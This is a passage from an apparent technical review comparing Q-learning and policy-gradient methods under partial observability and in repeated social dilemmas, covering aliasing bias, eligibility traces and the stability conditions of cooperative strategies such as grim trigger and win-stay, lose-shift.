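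The reverse experiment would give each PPO agent its own network. Without pooling, every agent would have to detect a difference of 1 in its own noisy payoffs, so the switch at r = 5 should become less sharp or at least take much longer to appear. PPO could still have an advantage, since its small policy steps average over many payoffs. The size of that advantage would show how much the choice of algorithm matters once information and experience are equal.

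Q-learning should also be tested with the punishment, local bonus and pretraining that the PPO variants received. With the punishment at r = 4.3, an agent with four cooperating neighbours gains 1.3 by cooperating, more than it gains in the plain game at r = 6. The punishment therefore has to apply to both algorithms in any comparison that uses it.

The easiest test, which needs no new code, is to repeat the Q-learning runs at r = 6 with a lower α, or one that shrinks over time, and leave everything else unchanged. If cooperation rises towards 1 − ε/2, noisy estimates caused the shortfall at r = 6, rather than hidden information or delayed consequences.

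## What theory says about learning values when part of the state is hidden

The lattice experiments cannot show whether hidden information hurts Q-learning more than it hurts policy gradients, but theorists in the 1990s gave two reasons to expect that it does. Both concern states that look identical to the agent, which are called aliased or merged because they share one row of the agent's table. First, the best policy for an agent that does not know its state is sometimes to randomise between actions, which a greedy agent cannot do. Second, Q-learning's updates carry errors from merged states back to states that the agent can identify perfectly. These errors can reduce cooperation in a social dilemma, but they come from one-step updates, which some policy-gradient methods also use.

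### Why it can pay to randomise

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, built an example with two actions, A and B, and two states that produce the same observation. A is the right action in one state and B in the other. The right action earns +1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is.

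| Policy | Rewards | Average per step | Discounted total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, with the state visible | +1 every time | +1 | 10 |
| Same action every time, best start | +1 once, then −1 | −1 | −8 |
| Fair coin | +1 and −1 equally often | 0 | 0 (expected) |
| Opposite of the last action, worst start | −1 once, then +1 | +1 | 8 |

An agent that always takes A is soon stuck in the state where A is wrong. Choosing each action by flipping a fair coin does better. It is the best memoryless policy (one that uses only the current observation) that keeps the same probabilities at every step. Since the payoffs could be any size, Singh and colleagues concluded that the best randomising policy of this kind can beat the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin.

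The problem disappears if the agent remembers its last action, because it can then work out which state it is in. After taking A, the agent is always in the state where B is right, since A was either right and moved it there or wrong and left it there.

Without this memory, a Q-learner's estimates depend on how it behaves while learning. Suppose it takes A 90% of the time. It then spends 90% of its time in the state where B is right, so A earns −0.8 on average and B earns +0.8. Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning converges if the agent follows a fixed policy that keeps trying every action. With γ = 0.9, their formula gives

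- Q(B) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8
- Q(A) = −0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.4

The greedy policy is therefore to take B every time. Its estimated value is 8, but its true value is −8 at best. If the agent switched to taking B 90% of the time, A would have the higher estimated value.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives similar conditions for convergence, including that the agent's behaviour during learning must lead to stable long-run frequencies of states and actions. An ordinary Q-learner changes its behaviour whenever its greedy action changes, so the theorem does not cover it. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) points out another limitation, that the greedy policy applies the same rule at every time step. This does not reduce the achievable reward when the agent sees the true state, but it rules out simple alternation when part of the state is hidden.

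Greedy action choice, not value learning itself, prevents the agent from randomising. Under the smoother choice rule that Barfuss and Mann used, an agent with equal value estimates for two actions would choose each with probability 1/2.

### How errors spread to states the agent can see

The misleading value of 8 arises in two steps. The agent first averages B's reward over the two merged states, in the proportions that its learning policy produces. The Q-learning target then adds the highest value at the next observation, as if the agent could keep taking B and earning 0.8 each time. But taking B more often changes those proportions and lowers B's average reward.

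This error also spreads to earlier states. Suppose an action in another state, which the agent can identify perfectly, leads to the merged pair with no immediate reward. Q-learning values that action at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent wrongly prefers it to a guaranteed payoff of 5, even though nothing about its current state is hidden.

The maximum makes the problem worse, but one-step updates can produce wrong values without it. Singh and colleagues describe an environment with six states and five observations, in which two different observations lead to the same merged observation. A payoff of 2 always follows a step later if the agent came from the first, and no payoff follows if it came from the second. If the agent arrives by both routes equally often, the merged observation appears to be worth 1, counting only this payoff. One-step updating then gives both earlier observations a value of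 0.9, when the correct values are 1.8 and 0.

Learning can correct for this by using more of the rewards that actually follow and relying less on the estimate at the next observation. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two. At λ = 0 the target is the one-step target, and at λ = 1 it contains only actual rewards. For values in between, a difference in reward k steps later has weight (γλ)^k. In the six-state example, λ = 0.9 gives values of 1.71 and 0.09, which are close to the correct ones.

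Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, tested this repair with SARSA(λ), a value-based method whose target uses the next action the agent takes instead of the highest-valued one. They set λ to 0.9 and lowered the exploration rate from 20% to zero over 200,000 actions. In one grid world, the agent saw only its eight neighbouring squares, so many positions looked alike. The agent learned routes totalling 416 steps from all 46 starting squares, compared with 404 for an agent that knows its position. An earlier exhaustive search had shown that 416 was the fewest possible for a deterministic memoryless policy.

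Loch and Singh checked every deterministic memoryless policy in two of the other three problems and confirmed that SARSA(λ) had found the best one. The last problem, an office with 89 states, had too many policies to check, but the agent reached the goal in 77% of trials, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier method they cite. Values of λ between 0.8 and 0.975 worked best throughout. A follow-up, *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, reports success even when the algorithm cuts off this look-ahead after a fixed number of steps.

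A value-based learner can cope with states it cannot tell apart if it uses longer returns, at least where a good deterministic policy exists, but longer returns make it harder to tell which action deserves the credit or blame. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) compared SARSA at λ = 1 with a policy-gradient method on a cart that carries loads but cannot sense whether it is loaded. Both had one bit of memory that the agent could set or clear, and they did about equally well over 50 runs. When the researchers added a second loading point that led to a penalty, only the policy-gradient method consistently came close to the best policy. They argue that SARSA assigned equal blame to every action in a failed trial, whereas the policy gradient assigned more to unlikely actions, such as an exploratory visit to the wrong loading point.

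### What policy gradients avoid

A policy gradient can do without value estimates altogether. The expected reward is a sum over possible histories, each weighted by its probability. That probability depends partly on the environment and partly on the agent's action probabilities, but only the action probabilities contain the parameters that the agent adjusts. The contribution of a reward at time t to the gradient is therefore

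γ^t · reward_t · Σ ∇ log π(a | o),

where the sum covers all the agent's actions up to time t. The value of the next observation does not appear, so the formula stays correct when observations fail to identify the state.

In the two-state example, an agent that takes A with probability p earns −(2p − 1)² per step on average. The gradient is −4(2p − 1), so policy gradient ascent moves p towards ½ from either side and reaches a random policy that a greedy Q-learner cannot learn.

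Such methods are guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1995), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved this for an algorithm that combines features of both families. It estimates a value for each observation and action from the rewards that actually follow, then makes the better actions slightly more probable. They showed that a small step of size s changes the average reward by s times the average advantage of the new actions, plus an error of order s². Small enough steps therefore keep raising the average reward until no action has a positive advantage. This algorithm also learns action values, so its guarantee suggests that Q-learning's trouble comes from one-step targets and greedy choice.

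Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a version of the algorithm on four problems. On the two merged states, the probability of choosing A started at 10% and approached 50%. The next problem was a five-option game similar to rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent that learned to exploit any predictable pattern. After 50,000 steps, all five probabilities were within 0.01 of the optimal mixture. That mixture earns 0 on average, while any fixed choice earns −1.

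Williams and Singh's third problem was a small grid in which the agent could sense only walls to its left and right, plus the goal and penalty squares. The agent earned 0.047 per step, against 0.024 for the best deterministic memoryless policy. In the last problem, the agent sent jobs to three servers without seeing how busy they were. It placed 95% of the jobs successfully, while the best deterministic policy placed 87%. Williams and Singh displayed single runs, but report that these were typical, based on statistics over several runs.

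These comparisons measure what an agent loses by not randomising. They do not include a Q-learner, which might do worse than the best deterministic policy. On the same small grid, Loch and Singh's SARSA agent earned 0.1124 per step without randomising once it could also see its previous observation. Adding one past observation raised the reward nearly four times as much as randomising did.

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) extended the policy-gradient argument to several agents with a shared payoff. It proved that agents adjusting their own policies separately make exactly the same updates as a central learner adjusting them all together. The proof requires every agent to receive the same reward, so it does not cover social dilemmas.

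Agents can move towards an inferior outcome even when they share the same payoffs. In one game, the first agent chose between a safe payoff of 5 and a risky branch, where both agents got 10 if their actions matched and −10 if they did not. If the second agent picks each action with a probability between 25% and 75%, the first has no reason to leave the safe branch. The learners typically moved towards the safe branch at first, but in all ten runs they eventually left it and earned close to 10.

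The group's main experiment simulated football on a 6 by 5 grid, with two policy-gradient agents playing against an opponent that followed a fixed strategy. Each agent saw only the four adjacent cells and who had the ball. For comparison, the researchers trained a single Q-learner that controlled both players and received both sets of observations. It learned well when it could see the whole field. With the restricted view, it found a good policy in some of its ten runs and a bad one in others, and the policy-gradient agents did considerably better. This is good evidence against one-step Q-learning with merged states, especially since the Q-learner had more information than either policy-gradient agent. However, the policy-gradient agents could also randomise, whereas the researchers evaluated the Q-learner's greedy policy, so the experiment does not separate the effect of randomising from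 that of the updates.

### A critic can bring the fault back

PPO's critic learns from targets much like those of Q-learning. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) shows how such targets can produce wrong values, using an example with two doors, one leading to treasure and one to a tiger. The dark rooms behind them look the same from inside. For an agent that always enters, one-step updating gives both doors the value γ / (2(1 − γ)), or 4.5 at γ = 0.9, although the agent can tell the doors apart. The paper calls this error aliasing bias. Asymmetric methods address it by giving the critic the hidden state during training, while the actor still uses only its own observations.

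Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, worked out exactly how much such a critic can worsen performance in a control problem where a hidden variable keeps pushing a visible one away from its target. The agent is penalized for deviations and for the effort of correcting them. The best memoryless policy incurs a penalty only 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's, but one-step actor-critic learning settles on a policy whose penalty is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless one. The critic's estimates mix the hidden variable's influence with the effect of the visible one, so it greatly overestimates the penalty from deviations and the actor corrects far too strongly.

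PPO has its own λ, which controls how many actual rewards enter the advantage estimate. Gözel calculated that the excess cost stays near a third up to λ = 0.95 and falls to about 1% by λ = 0.99. PPO runs of ten million steps followed the same pattern. The median cost over five runs was 45% above that of the best memoryless policy with λ = 0.9 and 6% above it with λ = 0.99. Giving PPO the last 32 observations made little difference at λ = 0.9, where the cost was still 44% too high. Memory had helped in an earlier implementation, so this result may depend on programming details.

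The safe value of λ also depends on how long the hidden influence lasts. At λ = 0.97, the calculated excess falls from 29.6% to 3.9% if the hidden variable changes twice as fast. Being a policy-gradient method is therefore not enough for PPO to avoid the problem, because its returns must also be long enough for its environment.

### Memory helps both families

An agent can learn well despite merged states if it remembers enough to tell them apart. Loch and Singh tested a SARSA agent on a simulated task in which a shuttle carries supplies between two space stations. The agent earned a reward of 1.02 per step using only the current observation, 1.37 when it also used one past observation, and 1.804 when it used two. The last result was about as good as that of planning methods that used memory and far more computation.

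When the relevant past is longer, researchers use recurrent networks, which carry a summary of earlier observations from step to step. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested whether agents could recall a one-bit cue after a delay. PPO with one type of recurrent network recalled it correctly every time at delays of up to 512 steps. A deep Q-learning method with the same type of network scored 0.458 on average across 18 other tasks, and 0.464 when the researchers left the recurrent part at its random initial values and trained only the rest. Both kinds of algorithm can evidently use such a memory, but the researchers tested them on different tasks, so the scores do not show which uses it better.

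*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares two recurrent methods at choosing drug doses for a simulated patient from incomplete and noisy measurements. Recurrent PPO scored 308.4 ± 37.0. Recurrent TD3, an actor-critic method that trains its policy on learned Q-values, scored 380.4 ± 12.2, close to the 388.8 it reached with full observation. The method that relies more on Q-values did better under partial observability, the opposite of what we would expect if policy gradients had a general advantage. However, this is one task with one agent, and TD3 is a hybrid, not plain Q-learning.

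Adding memory can also make a learner perform worse. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent Q-learners on games with fully visible and partly hidden versions. In the fully visible games, which don't require memory, every memory design they tested lowered the average score. The trained agents' value estimates also depended on old observations that were irrelevant to future reward, and noise in a single past frame could change their later actions. A recurrent agent that fails to cooperate may therefore have trouble learning to use its memory, even if its observations contain everything it needs.

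### From lost reward to lost cooperation

All these proofs and experiments concern reward, either for one agent or for agents that share a payoff, and lower reward does not necessarily mean less cooperation.

The inability to randomise seems a weak explanation for lost cooperation. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are all deterministic, so a greedy agent that remembers the previous round can play any of them. In a one-round game, randomising between cooperation and defection only reduces the agent's own payoff.

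However, the errors from one-step updates can destroy cooperation. For example, an agent might play the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9 against a partner that always plays tit-for-tat. Even if the agent remembers nothing, not even its own last action, it does best by cooperating every time. But a Q-learner with a single-row table compares the actions only by their immediate payoffs, which favour defection by c = 1, so it learns to defect.

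With longer returns, the agent's estimates include the partner's response in the next round. The estimated advantage of cooperating becomes

−c + γλb = −1 + 4.5λ.

This is positive whenever λ exceeds about 0.22. PPO at λ = 0.95 would estimate an advantage of about 3.3 and learn to cooperate, and so would SARSA at the same λ if it weights later rewards in this way. A one-step actor-critic would learn to defect, like the Q-learner. Hidden information leads Q-learning to defect here while PPO cooperates, and the two differ because PPO uses longer returns. Giving the agent memory of its own last action would also solve the problem, because that action determines what a tit-for-tat partner will do next.

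The result depends on the partner. Against a partner that always cooperates, defection earns more at any λ, so a better learner cooperates less. If neither player can see the past, longer returns still favour defection. Merged states also cannot explain why Q-learners on the lattice often defected at r = 6. As long as the hidden neighbours do not react to the agent, they add the same average amount to the payoff of either action, so cooperation still earns 1 more than defection.

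## Which cooperative strategies are stable for Q-learners and for policy learners

In the tit-for-tat example the partner's behaviour was fixed. When both players learn, a cooperative strategy lasts only if each player's learning keeps it in place while the other player follows it too. Geng and colleagues worked out when this happens, and their conditions depend on the payoffs, how much the agents value the future and what they observe, but not on whether they use Q-learning or an actor-critic method. If that is right, the incentives determine which outcomes can last, and any difference between the two kinds of method has to come from how they reach those outcomes.

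### One test for both families

The test starts from a candidate strategy for every agent, which prescribes one action for each observation. If everyone follows the candidate, each agent faces a fixed problem, and the value of taking any action a at observation o satisfies

Q(o, a) = expected reward + γ · Σ P(o′ | o, a) · Q(o′, prescribed action at o′),

where P(o′ | o, a) is the probability that o′ comes next. There is one such equation for each pair of observation and action, and together they form the Bellman system. It always has exactly one solution, because γ is below 1. Since a can be an action that the strategy does not prescribe, the solution includes the value of departing from the strategy once and then returning to it. The candidate passes if the prescribed action has a strictly higher value than every alternative, for every agent and at every observation.

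Geng and colleagues proved that a candidate solution is stable for ε-greedy Q-learners if every action it prescribes has a higher value than the alternatives. Stable means that learning restores the solution after any small disturbance of the Q-tables. Such a disturbance does not change anyone's greedy action, so behaviour stays the same and each agent's updates pull its table back towards the solution, as they would if it were learning alone. If some alternative has a higher value than the prescribed action, Q-learning has no equilibrium with those greedy actions.

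For actor-critic learners the argument runs through the probabilities. The probability X of an action changes at a rate proportional to

X · [Q(o, a) − V(o)],

where V(o) is the average value of the agent's actions at o. An agent that nearly always takes the prescribed action has a V(o) close to that action's value. Every alternative is then worth less than the average, and its probability shrinks.

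The two tests coincide only when exploration is rare. The Q-learning target assumes that the agent will act greedily from the next step on, whereas the critic's target includes the agent's exploratory actions. Both proofs also assume learning rates low enough for random variation in the rewards to average out.

### The strategies that pass in the repeated donation game

If both agents see the previous round, each has sixteen possible deterministic strategies. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) showed that only three of them can be an equilibrium when both players use the same one: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift.

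Always defect passes at any discount factor. Against a partner that defects whatever happens, cooperating costs c and brings nothing back.

With grim trigger, an agent that keeps cooperating earns b − c in every round, for a total of (b − c)/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is worth more when

γ > c/b.

With win-stay, lose-shift, a defection earns b, both players then defect for one round, and cooperation resumes in the round after that. The defector saves c now and loses one round of mutual cooperation, worth b − c, one step later. Cooperation is therefore worth more when γ(b − c) > c, or

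γ > c/(b − c).

Win-stay, lose-shift has a stricter stability condition than grim trigger because its punishment lasts one round instead of forever. With b = 3 and c = 1, grim trigger is stable above γ = 1/3 and win-stay, lose-shift above γ = 1/2. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, grim trigger needs γ above 2/3, while win-stay, lose-shift would need γ above 2, which is impossible. In general, win-stay, lose-shift can be stable only if b is more than twice c.

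Exploration changes these limits. The table gives them for very rare exploration and for ε = 0.1, calculated with the formulas that Geng and colleagues derived for Q-learners.

| Strategy | ε | Stable when b = 3, c = 1 | Stable when b = 1.5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | any | always | always |
| Grim trigger | near 0 | γ > 0.33 | γ > 0.67 |
| Grim trigger | 0.1 | 0.39 < γ < 0.97 | γ > 0.78 |
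| Win-stay, lose-shift | near 0 | γ > 0.50 | never |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.1 | γ > 0.65 | never |

Grim trigger has an upper limit on the discount factor because an agent that cares enough about the future stops playing it. After a defection, two grim players would defect forever if neither made mistakes, but at ε = 0.1 the partner cooperates by accident 5% of the time. If the agent cooperates in the same round, mutual cooperation returns and lasts about 20 rounds on average, until the partner's next slip. (The agent's own slips do not count, because the Q-learning target ignores them.) Each attempt lowers the agent's payoff by 1, but if it hardly discounts the future, a 5% chance of 20 good rounds is worth more than that. The agent therefore starts to cooperate after mutual defection, which changes its strategy from grim trigger to win-stay, lose-shift.

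Two grim players that never made a mistake would never reach this situation, but the test still covers it because a learner has a value estimate for every row of its table. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021), a successor to *Symmetric equilibrium* for agents that remember two rounds, also states that a learning equilibrium requires the best action after every history, including those that never occur in play.

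The upper limit on γ for grim trigger also fits simulations by Geng and colleagues. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, Q-learners that started out defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift as ε fell from 1 to 0.01. At ε = 0.01, grim trigger is stable in this game only below γ = 0.985, so win-stay, lose-shift was the only one of the two cooperative strategies that could last.

Tit-for-tat is unstable for a different reason. A tit-for-tat partner copies the agent's current action in the next round, so cooperating now lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises it by b one round later, whatever the partner has just done. If γb is greater than c, the agent does better by cooperating even after its partner defects. If γb is smaller, it does better by defecting even after its partner cooperates. In both cases, one of tit-for-tat's two responses is wrong. An agent that learns against tit-for-tat therefore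 moves to unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection, and two such learners cannot both keep playing tit-for-tat.

These thresholds matter when comparing algorithms, because the researcher chooses γ. With b = 2.05 and c = 1, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only above γ = 0.95. A PPO agent with γ = 0.99, the value in *TUC-PPO*, could keep it, but a Q-learner with γ = 0.9, the value Ku and colleagues used, could not. The difference would look like an effect of the algorithm, but swapping the two discount factors would reverse it.

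### What the agent must be able to see, and when

Cooperation fails at every discount factor if agents see nothing of the past, as the single-row table in the first section showed. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) explain in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that agents without memory cannot punish a defection, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own). Q-learners that explore too little can still cooperate, but that cooperation is not an equilibrium.

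Partial observability can also be a matter of degree. In a second model, Geng and colleagues let 100 agents meet in changing pairs, so agents can't count on meeting the same partner again. An agent's reputation is good if it cooperated in its last game and bad if it defected. Each agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good. Agents always defect against a partner they know to be bad, and learn whether to cooperate with one that seems good.

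Suppose that everyone else cooperates with good partners. An agent that defects saves c and gets a bad reputation. Its next partner notices with probability q and then defects, which costs the agent b one step later. The agent can restore its reputation by cooperating in that same game, so the loss ends there. Cooperation is stable when

γq > c/b.

Only the product of γ and q matters, so hidden information and impatience therefore harm cooperation in the same way. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, cooperation survives if agents see at least 38% of reputations when b = 3, or about 75% when b = 1.5. These thresholds don't depend on the learning algorithm.

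The agent does not have to see what other agents did. In the two-state donation game from the first section, each agent sees only whether the environment is productive or degraded. If cooperation brings b_A in the productive state and b_B in the degraded one, an agent that defects once saves c and then spends a round in a state where the benefit is smaller by b_A − b_B. Cooperating in both states is stable when

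γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, unconditional cooperation is stable if γ exceeds 1/3. It is never stable in the ordinary repeated game, but here defection leads to the lower benefit even if the partner does not punish it.

Degradation is a weaker punishment for defection in larger groups. In a public goods version, each defector raises the chance of degradation by one over the group size, so an agent in a large group has little effect on the next state. Geng and colleagues found that cooperation in both states is stable only in groups smaller than r_A + γ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the enhancement factors in the two states. With their values of r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit is 4.4. In their simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

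In all these conditions, cooperation lasts only if the later loss from defecting, discounted for the delay and weighted by the chance that anyone notices, is larger than the immediate gain. If news of a defection took d rounds to reach the agent's partners, the condition in the reputation model would become γ^d · q > c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, cooperation could survive a delay of ten rounds if agents always saw reputations (q = 1), but only three if they saw half of them (q = 0.5). With γ = 0.99, it could survive a delay of 40 rounds even if they saw only half.

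This clarifies the claim in *LMFPPO-UBP* that Q-learning has trouble with long-term dependencies. A consequence that arrives too late is discounted too heavily to affect either kind of learner. A Q-learner can handle a shorter delay if its observations show that the consequence is coming. In the extended reputation model, it would have to observe that news of its defection was spreading. That situation would then have its own row in the Q-table, and one-step updates could carry the later loss back to the defection.

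If the rounds in between all look alike, the equivalence between the two families may not extend to policy learners that use longer returns. The actor-critic method in the proof has a one-step critic, so it shares Q-learning's errors about states that look the same, and the Bellman system contains those errors too. In the previous section's example of a memoryless agent with a tit-for-tat partner, the Bellman system ranks defection first, whereas PPO with longer returns can learn to cooperate. The shared test therefore rules out a difference in stable strategies when agents see everything relevant, but PPO can still have an advantage when they do not.

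### How Q-learners can get from defection to cooperation

Since always defect is also stable, two learners can keep defecting even when win-stay, lose-shift would give them higher rewards. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift under certain conditions. The proof assumes self-play, meaning that both players use the same Q-table. They start in mutual defection, with defection as the greedy action in every row, and some initial values are optimistic, meaning higher than the current strategy's return. The discount factor must exceed the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift.

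The steps are easiest to follow with numbers. Let b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.6, and suppose the table starts as follows:

| Previous round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 1 | 2 |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 4 |

1. Both players defect and earn 0, so the value of defecting after mutual defection sinks from 2 towards 0. The value of cooperating there stays at 1, because nobody tries it. Once the value of defecting falls below 1, both players cooperate.
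2. Both have now cooperated, and the second row still favours defection, so they defect in the next round and cooperate again in the one after. Bertrand and colleagues call this alternating strategy lose-shift. While it lasts, the value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 4 towards 1.875.
3. When that value drops below 3, the players also cooperate after mutual cooperation. They have reached win-stay, lose-shift. The value of cooperating rises from 3 towards 5, its correct long-run value, and the strategy no longer changes.

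If the starting value for cooperating after mutual defection is below 0, the players never take the first step and keep playing always defect. If the starting value for cooperating after mutual cooperation is below 1.875, they get stuck at the second step and alternate forever. A learner can pick up optimistic starting values by playing at random first. A random partner cooperates half the time, so every action looks better than it will against a partner that defects.

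This proof covers agents that never explore. Bertrand and colleagues also proved that when the exploration and learning rates are both small, the players reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating strategy with high probability. In 100 simulations for each combination of the two rates, cooperation was more likely when both were low, and it never appeared when agents took the inferior action 20% of the time. Deep Q-learners that had first trained against a random player also learned to always defect before they reached win-stay, lose-shift, after about 6,000 iterations.

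This result depends heavily on the shared table. Without exploration, two players who use the same table and have just chosen the same action will choose matching actions again. They experience only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they never learn what defecting against a cooperator earns, which is the temptation that defines the dilemma. Sharing parameters does not produce this effect by itself. The PPO agents on the lattice shared a network, but each drew its action separately from the network's probabilities, so their data included the gains from defecting alone from the start. Bertrand and colleagues say that self-play is crucial to their proof, and they leave policy gradients to future work.

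Separate Q-learners cooperate less readily. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) simulated pairs of Q-learners, each with its own table, a memory of one round, and constant learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1. He varied the payoffs and the discount factor over nearly the whole range in which grim trigger is an equilibrium. Cooperative strategies appeared in only part of that range, and the point at which they began to appear was about the same for optimistic and pessimistic initial values.

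Some of the shortfall follows from Schaefer's definition, which counts a pair as cooperative only if it returns to cooperation after mutual defection. Grim trigger does not return, and win-stay, lose-shift does but needs a higher discount factor to be stable. His results also depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, which does not appear in grim trigger's stability condition for the general prisoner's dilemma, γ > (T − R)/(T − P). S does not affect a pair that is already cooperating, but during learning a player receives it every time they try cooperation before the other does, and the lower it is, the sooner they give up.

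### Policy gradients when agents can leave a partner

For policy gradients, the most complete derivation of a route to cooperation adds partner selection to the game. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies a population in which each agent learns only its probability of cooperating and observes nothing about its partner or the past. An agent plays a few rounds in a row, then updates with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that uses the actual sum of later rewards and needs no critic. The payoffs are those of the donation game with c added to each, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

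A fixed rule determines after each round whether a pair stays together. Russell and colleagues proved that the average dynamics lead to complete defection if pairs always stay together or always split up. In earlier simulations, reported in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), learning agents mostly cooperated after about 15,000 episodes when they could select partners, but quickly learned to defect when pairing was random.

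Under the rule called out-for-tat, a pair stays together only if both cooperated. With two rounds, the average advantage of cooperating is then

b · Var − 2c,

where Var is the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population. The term 2c is the cost of cooperating in both rounds. The other term comes from the second round. An agent that defects always gets a new, average partner, whereas one that cooperates keeps its partner if that partner cooperated too, and such a partner is more likely than average to cooperate again. How much more likely depends on how much the agents differ.

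If half the population cooperates 10% of the time and the other half 90%, the variance is 0.16. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the advantage is 0.48 − 0.2 = 0.28, and cooperation rises. If everyone cooperates half the time, all partners are equally good, so the variance is 0 and the advantage is −0.2. The variance of these probabilities cannot exceed 1/4, so the advantage can be positive in a two-round game only if b > 8c. Longer games relax this requirement because a good partnership then brings benefits over more rounds.

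Random variation in learning can make agents differ enough for cooperation to be advantageous. The main simulations had 1,000 agents and an initial variance of 0.05. At that variance, the formula gives cooperation an advantage of −0.05, which slightly favours defection, yet a cluster of cooperators formed beside a cluster of defectors. Russell and colleagues also started a population with every agent at exactly 50%. At low learning rates, the agents stayed too similar to favour cooperation, while a higher rate spread them out and produced a cooperative cluster. None of these populations reached full cooperation, and the theory predicts the same split between cooperators and defectors in the long run.

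In this model, hidden information would put ordinary Q-learning at a disadvantage. With a one-row table, it would leave out the benefit of keeping a good partner. REINFORCE includes that benefit because it counts all later rewards. As in the tit-for-tat example, the advantage comes from longer returns, not from policy gradients as such.

### Same equilibria, different routes

The shared test does not show how often each kind of learner reaches a cooperative equilibrium. Every stable strategy has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Askenazi-Golan and colleagues have proved that both Q-learning and gradient methods converge to certain strict equilibria of repeated games when they start close enough. It describes the size of the basins as an open problem.

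Martucci and colleagues studied a value-based method in which agents act on a set of Q-values that moves a fraction of the way towards newly learned values after each batch of experience. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where both grim trigger and always defect are stable, changing that fraction leaves both equilibria in place but moves the border between their basins of attraction. Smaller steps lead to cooperation more often for some payoffs and discount factors, and to defection more often for others. Policy-gradient methods also move in small steps, so we should not expect gradual change alone to make them more cooperative.

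In the available results, plain policy gradients often fail to reach mutual cooperation. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) started learners from a grid of 441 points in the Stag Hunt, an easier game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Only 27.0% of the starting points led to mutual cooperation, compared with 42.6% for a learning-aware version. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, plain policy gradients stayed close to the minimum level of cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) found that differences in learning rates between agents can determine whether a population of gradient learners ends in unconditional defection or nearly full cooperation.

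Actor-critic agents did much better when Geng and colleagues gave them an easier choice. The agents chose among 100 predefined strategies instead of single actions. Each strategy set the probabilities of cooperating after a partner's cooperation and after its defection. A strategy's reward was its long-run payoff against the current population, so the agents did not have to discover delayed consequences themselves. They moved from always defect to tit-for-tat, then to a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and then kept cycling among three strategies with cooperation close to 100%. No single strategy was stable, so cooperation can last without a stable equilibrium.

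The families also differ in how quickly they can leave defection once it is established. In the actor-critic equation, the probability of cooperating changes in proportion to X(1 − X), so for the same advantage, an agent that cooperates 1% of the time changes about 25 times more slowly than one that cooperates half the time. The REINFORCE equation squares this factor, so the difference is about 640 times. An ε-greedy Q-learner keeps trying cooperation at a constant rate and switches as soon as the values of cooperating and defecting cross. This lets it leave defection more easily, but it can also abandon cooperation after a few unlucky rewards.

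This may be what happened on the lattice at r = 6, where cooperation passes the test for both families but many Q-learners still defected. The proof of stability assumes that random variation averages out, but it would not at the high learning rates that some lattice studies use.

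## How exploration and random fluctuations raise or lower cooperation

The stability test compares the true long-run values of actions, but a Q-learner acts on estimates, and exploration determines which estimates stay up to date. Agents can therefore cooperate for long periods even when no strategy in the previous section supports cooperation. This is clearest in agents with no memory of past play, because they cannot reward or punish earlier actions.

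### Cycles without retaliation

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, simulated a free-rider game. Two agents each hold $2 and choose whether to invest it in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before they split it equally. Investing costs an agent c = 2 − g and gives the other b = g, so this is the donation game plus a fixed $2 each.

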